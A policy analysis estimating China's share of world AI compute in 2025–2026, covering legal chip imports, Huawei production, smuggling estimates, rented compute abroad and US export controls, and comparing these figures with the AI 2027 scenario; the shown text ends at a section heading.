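| Chips counted | H100e, end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Kind of measure | Compared with 2.4 million |
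|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.2 million | 6% | Owned, from vendors' records | 50% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.9 million | 9.5% | Located in China | 79% |
| All domestic, legal, smuggled and rented chips | 2.8 million | 14% | Used by Chinese companies | 117% |

The 1.2 million figure is the sum of ChinaTalk's figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. It agrees well with Epoch AI's "just over 5%", as expected, because ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI. The 1.9 million figure adds Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. ChinaTalk's own total for chips inside China is close to this, at 1.8 million, because it estimates less smuggling but includes more Chinese designers. The 2.8 million figure comes only from ChinaTalk.

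The world total is also an estimate. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported an earlier Epoch AI figure of just over 15 million. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that world capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 15 million becomes 20 million in three months, so the lower figure may be from a quarter earlier. Dividing China's 2.8 million by 15 million would raise its share from 14% to 19%, so the Chinese and world totals must be from the same date.

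These totals are all out of date. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved the sale of another 879,868 AI chips to China, though Mathur points out in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that approval does not mean the chips were delivered.

### Which comparison with AI 2027 is like for like?

Dean's 2.4 million H100e is an estimate of the compute that China uses, including rented and smuggled chips, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. Dean's figure was about 15% too low, but he also expected less compute worldwide, so his estimate of China's share, 13% to 14%, almost exactly matches ChinaTalk's 14%.

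The totals match partly by luck. Dean thought that China's four largest technology companies owned 8% to 9% of the world's compute, but all Chinese companies together had legally acquired only about 6%. He allowed about 4.5% for compute that reached Chinese users in other ways, whereas ChinaTalk's figures for smuggled and rented chips add up to over 7%. Chinese companies therefore owned less compute than Dean expected and depended more on smuggling and renting, which Washington could try to stop.

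Kokotajlo and Lifland do not mention rented chips, so the 12% in *AI 2027* is best compared with the stock inside China, which is 1.9 million H100e, or 9.5% of the world's total. The midpoint of their mid-2025 and mid-2026 figures would put China's stock at about 2.2 million H100e at the end of 2025.

These numbers understate the shortfall because the scenario counts each Ascend 910C as only 0.4 of an H100. About a million of the scenario's 910Cs arrive in the second half of 2025. Counting them at the usual 0.8 would add 0.4 million H100e and raise the scenario's stock to about 2.6 million. Huawei had sold only about 650,000 910Cs in total by the end of that year.

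For 12% of the world's chips to have been inside China, smugglers would have had to bring in 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, depending on whether chips from the smaller Chinese designers are counted. That is within Epoch AI's range for smuggling, which extends to 1.6 million, but well over 1.5 times its median estimate.

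## What do US export controls stop, and what do they let through?

Legal imports supplied only about a quarter of the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025, mainly because of US export controls. Chinese companies had bought about 460,000 H100e from Nvidia and AMD by then, a little over 2% of the world's stock. Probably fewer than 100,000 more arrived in the first ten months of 2026. Separate controls limit how many chips China can make for itself, by denying it equipment, memory and access to foreign factories.

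The controls have worked less well against smuggling, and until November 2026 they allowed Chinese companies to rent almost any chip abroad. Beijing now also keeps chips out. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, but Beijing has refused most of them.

### The chip rules from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, the United States barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The ban included the then-new H100. The rule covered only chips that reached both a threshold for arithmetic speed and a threshold for the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, whose slower links kept them outside the rule. The slower links made large training runs harder but barely reduced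 the compute in each chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the limit on link speed and added a limit on computing speed per square millimetre of silicon. These changes barred the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just under the new limits, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 against a licence threshold of 2,400. The rule set no limit on memory, so Nvidia did not have to slow the H20's memory.

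The first three rows of this table use ChinaTalk's estimates. The last is a rough calculation explained below.

| Period | Chips sold legally to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Nvidia A100 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 and H800 | 155,000 |
| Late 2023 to 2025 | Nvidia H20 and AMD MI308X | 246,000 |
| January to October 2026 | Nvidia H200 | Probably under 100,000 |

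Nvidia sold nearly all of the H20s between early 2024 and April 2025, or roughly 200,000 H100e a year. That is only slightly more than Chinese companies bought in the year they could buy the H800, although the world was adding about 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. The 2023 rule therefore kept China's legal purchases nearly flat while everyone else's grew.

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and components it could no longer use. In July, the administration said it would grant licences. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about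 $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

The Biden administration also issued a much broader rule in January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted most countries into tiers and limited their chip purchases. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### Washington approves the H200

On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200. McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for China, with over six times the processing power of the H20. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory, so each counts as one H100e. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia also wanted to sell chips from its newer Blackwell generation, but the administration did not agree.

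BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would deny applications for such chips, and it now began to judge each one individually. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Sales to China could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
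- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chips passing through the United States on their way to China incurred a 25% tariff.

Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By May, it had also approved the sale of about 880,000 AI chips. If all had been H200s and had arrived, they would have increased the compute inside China by nearly half.

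### Beijing keeps most of them out

Chinese officials were already encouraging companies to boycott American chips unless they had no alternative, and were reportedly planning to cap imports of advanced ones, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In July 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

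By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also said China had largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

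McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Beijing then got access to a far better chip but refused most of those too. A lasting wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains both refusals more simply, though Beijing could still have been holding out for Blackwell.

### How many H200s arrived in 2026?

In July, a US official described H200 exports to China as "minimal", and Nvidia's August forecast for the following quarter included no data-centre revenue from China. But Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, disclosed the sales on 17 November and said the company was no longer shipping such products to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

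The $2.4 billion covers all licensed data-centre products from Nvidia's Hopper generation, including the H20 and the H200. If it all came from H200s at an assumed $25,000 to $35,000 each, Nvidia sold about 70,000 to 95,000 of them. Some of those may still have been in Hong Kong. Deliveries of 10,000 each to several companies suggest that 30,000 to 60,000 entered the mainland, plus whatever intermediaries brought in. The total for the year to October was therefore probably under 100,000. That is about 0.2% of the world stock at the end of 2026, assuming the stock grows 2.5-fold to 50 million H100e by then.

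The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same assumed price, 600,000 H200s would cost $15 billion to $21 billion, at least six times what Nvidia says it sold to China in the quarter. Earlier sales cannot easily explain the gap if exports were still minimal in July. Most of the chips may still have belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, or the two sources may have overstated the number.

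If the stockpile exists, it matters a great deal to China but much less to the world. Releasing it would add about 1.2 percentage points to China's share of world AI compute at the end of 2026. Beijing could release the chips without a new US decision if they are already licensed.

### What remains legal

BIS issued another rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling, though it largely exempts American companies operating there. The rule formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule as well. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a legal analysis of the rule, does not list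 the H200 licensing policy among the changes. Nvidia's halt may therefore be a business decision, or a response to Beijing, rather than a legal requirement.

China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not name them. The US Congress has bills pending on chipmaking equipment and on checks of where exported chips end up. One of them, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way of verifying their location. Such checks would mostly affect smuggling and would make little difference to chips that Nvidia sells to China with a licence.

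Chinese companies can also still buy weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a card for powerful desktop computers, at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. They want the cards mainly for inference. Orders from all Chinese customers exceed 6 million, but Nvidia reportedly told its partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for.

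NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* reports that commercial deliveries begin in the first quarter of 2027, so none of these cards will count towards 2026. If Nvidia designed the card to stay under the 2023 rule's limit of 4,800 TPP, each one is worth at most 0.3 of an H100. Filling 5% to 10% of 6 million orders would then give China at most 90,000 to 180,000 H100e. That is similar to the yearly pace of H20 sales in 2024, but the world's stock will be about 15 times as large at the end of 2027 as it was at the end of 2024 if it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

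### Controls on what goes into a chip

US rules on finished chips affect what China can import. Separate rules limit domestic production by restricting the machines, memory and factories that Chinese chip designers need. The production rules do not reduce imports of licensed H200s, which arrive with their memory attached. Approving more Nvidia chips also does not help SMIC make better ones.

Controls on chipmaking equipment began under the first Trump administration, and the Biden administration expanded them from 2022. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and the United States and its allies restrict many other tools used in advanced production. McGuire and CSIS disagree about much else, but both say these controls have held China at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. CSIS also cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen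 has built a prototype EUV machine, partly from components of older ASML machines, but a prototype is still far from a production line.

The United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its controls in December 2024. Foreign suppliers can no longer sell it separately to China, although they can still sell it inside an approved chip. H200 chips sold to China therefore contain HBM3e, a type of memory that Huawei could not legally buy for its own chips. McGuire cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, that an HBM shortage kept Huawei from finishing most of the chips for which it had processor dies in 2025.

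The largest known failure has been in the controls on foreign foundries, or contract chipmakers. American rules barred TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei ordered them through other companies. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A 910C uses two of these dies and provides about 0.8 H100e, so three million dies could provide up to 1.2 million H100e if all of them worked and Huawei had enough memory. That upper limit is over two and a half times the compute that Nvidia and AMD had legally sold to China by the end of 2025.

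The TSMC dies also make it hard to tell how much China produced itself. ChinaTalk's count of 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs required about 1.9 million dies, since a 910B uses one and a 910C uses two. TSMC could have supplied all of them, even if a fair number were defective.

BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to presume that an advanced processor die is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule makes that presumption harder to overcome when the designer is Chinese, and it applies to chip packagers as well as foundries. Foundries and packagers anywhere in the world now also need a licence to export covered chips designed by any company that BIS has not approved or authorised. These changes could prevent another order like Huawei's, but they cannot recover the dies Huawei already has.

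### Do the controls hold China back?

McGuire argues that the controls work because China cannot make enough chips to replace those it cannot buy. He calculates that even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates suggest, they would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. He also estimates that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Probably fewer than 100,000 H200s have actually been delivered.

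A rough estimate of how much compute the controls have kept out of China can start from McGuire's figure that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue there before the controls. Nvidia made about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, or about 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. If Chinese companies had bought 20% to 25% of that, they would have had 2.6 to 3.3 million H100e of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and smuggled chips add up to only about 0.9 million.

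On these numbers, the controls reduced the Nvidia compute inside China by about two-thirds. Chinese companies also rent about a million H100e abroad, which brings the total they could use to 1.9 million and shrinks the reduction to between a quarter and two-fifths. The true effect is probably smaller, because American companies increased their AI spending much faster than Chinese ones after 2022, and China's share of Nvidia's sales would have fallen anyway. But the controls may have caused part of that difference in spending. McGuire attributes the low investment of Chinese cloud companies mainly to their lack of chips.

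Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned on 12 November 2026, argued instead that giving up the Chinese market hurt the United States. He said the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips from a near-monopoly to effectively nothing. The Trump administration made a similar argument for selling the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in January that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

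According to CSIS, China spent years and an estimated $150 billion of public money trying to replace foreign chips. It aimed to supply 70% of its own demand by 2025 but reached only about 30%, partly because Chinese customers preferred foreign products. CSIS argues that the controls weakened that preference by making foreign supply unreliable. Chinese companies supplied 10% to 15% of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. TrendForce, a market-research company, expects Chinese designers to supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026.

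These market shares are compatible with McGuire's argument, because the domestic share can rise while the total supply of chips falls. Suppose controls cut a country's purchases of foreign chips from 80 to 30, while its purchases of domestic chips rise from 20 to 30. The domestic share grows from 20% to 50%, but the country gets 60 chips instead of 100. The equipment figures are also weak evidence here, because CSIS thinks the gains probably came mostly from older production lines, which do not make AI processors. The AI chips counted as domestic also include Huawei's, many of which contain TSMC dies.

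The disagreement is over whether American sales would take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, an extra H200 adds to China's compute without displacing an Ascend chip. Conditions in late 2026 suggest China is short of every kind of chip. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. Chinese buyers are also ordering far more desktop cards than Nvidia expects to make. When BIS restricted rented compute in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

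This is good evidence that the controls reduce China's compute in the short term, which is what matters for a forecast of 2027. The argument that they help Chinese chipmakers in the longer term is harder to dismiss. A chipmaker that expects foreign rivals to return may invest less in new factories, and customers that have rewritten their software for Ascend chips may not go back to Nvidia. But Beijing's treatment of the H200 weakens the case for loosening the controls in response. Even after Washington approved this better chip, Chinese chipmakers kept most of their protection from foreign competition because their own government provided it.

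Both sides also have commercial interests in the argument. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, only 2.2% of its reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter, so it could gain a great deal by regaining its old position there. It has little need of Chinese customers in the meantime. Kress said the November rule would not reduce the company's revenue because other buyers had unmet demand. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has lobbied for strict controls, which slow down its Chinese competitors. One of the CSIS paper's three authors is a trade lawyer who specialises in the semiconductor industry.

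Sales figures from 2025 don't show whether the controls raised Huawei's output by sending it new customers. Its output in H100e roughly tripled in the year that H20 sales stopped, but Huawei could equally have been using up its TSMC dies. Once those dies are gone, growth in SMIC's output of working AI dies should help distinguish the two explanations. If demand was holding Chinese chipmakers back, that output should grow quickly, because Huawei has more orders than it can fill. If equipment and memory are the limit, it should grow slowly despite those orders, and a renewed supply of H200s would add to China's total without reducing Huawei's sales.

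## How many banned chips are smuggled into China?

Smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100e of banned Nvidia chips into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is more than the 460,000 H100e Chinese companies had bought legally from Nvidia and AMD, and about a third of all the AI compute inside the country. But the 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has counted these chips directly, so the estimates scale up from the cases prosecutors and journalists have found.

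Epoch AI built two models to estimate how many banned chips are smuggled into China. One starts from chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains abroad, and the other from dealers who sell banned chips inside China. The two models should give similar totals because a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a Chinese buyer.

### Scaling up from the known cases

For the first model, Epoch AI listed the diversions that indictments and press investigations alleged for 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the total.

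The list could overstate smuggling, because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It also leaves out everything that nobody has discovered. The model corrects for both problems:

smuggled compute = alleged diversions × fraction that reached China ÷ fraction of smuggling that has come to light

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. A simplified calculation using the midpoints gives 106,000 H100e from Supermicro, 55,000 from Megaspeed and 30,000 from the smaller cases, or 191,000 in all. A further 20% reduction for inaccurate reporting brings this to 153,000.

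The table divides 153,000 by several detection rates. The last two columns add the 1.2 million H100e of legal imports and Huawei chips that China had at the end of 2025, and use a world stock of 20 million.

| Smuggling that has come to light | Smuggled H100e | Part of the compute inside China | China's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 56% | 14% |
| 25% | 610,000 | 34% | 9% |
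| 60% | 260,000 | 18% | 7% |
| 80% | 190,000 | 14% | 7% |

Epoch AI's full simulation, which varies every input at once, gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone produces almost the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from that input.

The detection rate also has the least evidence behind it. The median of about 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects investigators to uncover more of this trade than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The discrepancy hardly matters, because raising the rate from 60% to 80% removes about 65,000 H100e from the simplified total, whereas lowering it from 25% to 10% adds over 900,000.

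Dividing by a low detection rate also magnifies any mistake about a large case. At a 25% detection rate, each H100e on the list adds 3.2 H100e to the total after the reduction for inaccurate reporting. Megaspeed's 111,000 missing H100e would add about 355,000 if they all went to China, and nothing if none did.

### Counting the dealers

The second model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. This approach and many of the model's inputs come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

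The *Wall Street Journal* found about 70 dealers openly advertising banned Nvidia chips in July 2024 and contacted 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search and assumed the true number was between 38 and 150, since some advertisers might have had nothing to sell and some dealers might not have advertised. They assumed each dealer sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

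The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, which gives 120,000 chips a year. But the low ends multiply to fewer than 8,000 chips and the high ends to 1.8 million, so a rough count of dealers doesn't narrow the estimate much.

Epoch AI used the same ranges for 2024. For 2025 it widened the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US government had stopped H20 sales. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of banned chips entered China in those months, almost $400 million of them through a single seller. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers reporters could find, and scaled up the total to include the rest. The result for both years is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000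 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the models by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the two, giving more weight to the model based on known cases. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the dealer model's result, because both models allow a small chance of very large totals, and a very large draw from either pulls the average up.

Averaging also narrows the range, so the combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either model. These two models are more likely than independent ones to both be far too high, because five of the same smuggling cases appear on both lists, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the chips in the *Financial Times* report may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. A low end of around 200,000 would be safer.

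### How independent are the published estimates?

Three groups have published estimates, and their medians look reassuringly close:

| | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | – | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

But the three estimates share too much to count as separate measurements. ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 resembles the one Grunewald and Fist ran for 2024, and Epoch AI reused Grunewald and Fist's dealer numbers. Both 2025 estimates also rely on the *Financial Times* report and the Supermicro indictment. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

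Epoch AI's most independent estimate combines a list of known smuggling cases with a detection rate. Its median is lower than that of Epoch's dealer model, but the two ranges overlap so much that the difference means little.

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 30% more chips were smuggled in 2025 than ChinaTalk does, but over 50% more compute, because it thinks about half of the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. One Blackwell chip, the B200, provides about 2.5 H100e of compute. The Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* report both describe Blackwell chips reaching China in large numbers, so Epoch AI's higher figure for compute per chip seems justified.

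Grunewald and Fist may also have given too little weight to large diversions. They modelled a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass many of them on to China. They estimated only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, it has since become one of the largest.

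### What is alleged and what is proven

Most of the compute in the known cases rests on allegations:

| Case | What is at issue | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers | 141,000 | US indictment, March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 missing chips | 111,000 | Press investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Taiwanese case | 74 servers said to have reached China | About 1,500 | Taiwanese indictment, August 2026 |

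US prosecutors charged three Supermicro employees, including a co-founder, in March 2026, alleging that they sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million of these servers reached China in April and May 2025. In proportion, that would be about 29,000 H100e. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes at least half did. Supermicro responded to earlier reports of smuggling by saying that it follows US export rules.

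The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia located the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or at sites that Nvidia did not check. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced Megaspeed's owners and found possible ties to China, which might explain a motive but don't show where the chips went.

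Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees. The prosecutors allege that the group bought 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip, to resell in China, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation. Taiwanese customs intercepted 56, and the other 74 allegedly reached Chinese customers. At eight chips per server, those 74 would hold about 600 chips, or 0.2% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

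*AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, describes another American case from March 2026. The FBI arrested three people accused of falsely certifying that 750 servers, worth about $170 million, were not going to China. The case is far larger than the Taiwanese one, but the servers were worth only about 7% of the value in the Supermicro indictment.

If investigators had found only a tenth of the smuggling by April 2026, one might expect more cases of Supermicro's size to emerge soon afterwards. The Taiwanese case is far smaller, but this is only weak evidence against the lowest detection rates because investigations are slow. US officials had put a hold on shipments to the company in the Supermicro case long before the public learned of the allegations.

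### What trade records add

Customs records can show signs of smuggling even when no one is caught. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in exports to China. Selling banned chips is legal in China, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than from officials abroad.

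The larger cases on Epoch AI's list imply a price of $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e. At those prices, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 130,000 to 210,000 H100e. That amount, through one country, is a fifth to a third of the median estimate for all smuggling.

But some of the difference may not be smuggling. Customs agencies usually record imports by where goods were made and exports by where they are going next. A legal server assembled in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong could therefore appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips. The records are consistent with hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, but they don't rule out a much smaller number.

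Malaysia's own imports are even weaker evidence of how many chips are smuggled into China. TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that the country was buying very large quantities of AI chips whose final destination was unclear. Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysian data centres, so we can't tell from import figures how many chips stay in Malaysia and how many go on to China.

C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had been diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly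 and says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. The figures show that banned chips were still reaching Chinese institutions in early 2026, but they are not a useful estimate of how many.

### How much does China depend on them?

In *AI 2027*, smuggled GB300s supply 30% of the compute China adds between mid-2025 and mid-2026. They are worth 450,000 H100e in the scenario, but would be worth about 300,000 by the usual 8-bit conversion.

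The closest real figure is Epoch AI's estimate that 480,000 H100e were smuggled into China in 2025. Huawei added about 530,000 that year, legal H20 sales roughly 70,000, and the smaller Chinese designers at most 200,000. Smuggled chips would then be about two-fifths of the new compute inside China. The scenario was therefore right that China depended heavily on smuggling, and if anything understated how much.

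The scenario's 12% could be right for the chips inside China, but only if about 1.2 million H100e were smuggled in. In the simplified calculation, that would mean investigators had found only 13% of the smuggling. Above that amount, smuggled chips would exceed legal imports and Huawei's chips combined. Smuggling on either scale is unlikely on current evidence, but Epoch AI's range includes both.

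Grunewald and Fist give a much lower share for 2024. They estimate that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired, with a median of 10%. Their share is lower mostly because they count enough foreign-made processor dies for 750,000 to 1.1 million Huawei Ascend 910Cs, or about 600,000 to 900,000 H100e, whereas Huawei's estimated sales that year were only 180,000. With the sales figure and a million legal H20s, their smuggling estimate would be about a quarter of China's new compute.

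A smuggled chip may be less useful than its H100e rating suggests. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well Chinese engineers can repair them. One dealer told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. That many chips can run a finished model for users or support small experiments, but they are less useful for the giant national cluster in *AI 2027* unless the government gathers chips from many owners.

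### Did smuggling grow in 2026?

Epoch AI's estimate ends with 2025, and the evidence since then is indirect. Smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose only about 1.7-fold, so part of that growth came from better chips. The April 2025 restrictions on the H20 also contributed, because they gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy on the unofficial market.

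Epoch AI suggested in April 2026 that the disruption of several large smuggling operations might reduce the flow of chips. Prosecutions in the United States and Taiwan since March have probably made suppliers more careful. Licensed H200s could have replaced some smuggled chips, but the Chinese government let few of them in.

Prices also suggest that supply has not kept up with demand. In 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. By the end of October 2026, unofficial prices for H200 servers had tripled in a year. Smuggling may have fallen, or it may have grown more slowly than demand, and we can't determine which from prices alone. But a large surge in smuggling would be hard to reconcile with such a steep price increase.

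Smuggling the same number of chips would still bring in more compute as smugglers switched to newer models. If they moved 280,000 chips again in 2026 and all of them were Blackwells, the smuggled compute would rise from 480,000 to about 700,000 H100e. But the compute added in the rest of the world is growing faster. Smuggled chips were about 4% of the world's new compute in 2025, and they would have to reach about 1.2 million H100e to stay at 4% in 2026. Unless the trade was much larger than the evidence indicates, smuggling added less to China's share of world compute in 2026 than in 2025.

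## How much compute do Chinese firms rent abroad?

Chinese companies rent about 0.7 million or 1.0 million H100e of compute abroad, according to the two published estimates, or 3% to 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers, so the true figure could easily be double the lower estimate. US rules generally allowed this trade until 19 November 2026. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to rent more than a small amount of compute to Chinese companies, and those already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

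### Why renting was legal

US export controls cover goods, software and technology sent to another country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia receives none of these, only the results of its calculations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had therefore advised cloud providers that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale.

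In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could no longer buy them. But the rule did not expressly cover renting, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips. BIS restated the ban on purchases in May 2026. It added that legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

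Some limits applied to renting. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that Americans who supported certain activities might need a licence from BIS or the Treasury, and that giving a customer remote access to controlled technology could itself count as an export. But an ordinary Chinese company, which could not buy any of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, could rent as many as it could pay for.

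Chinese companies could also legally rent compute inside the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) suggests that they mostly avoided doing so because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil.

### Two estimates

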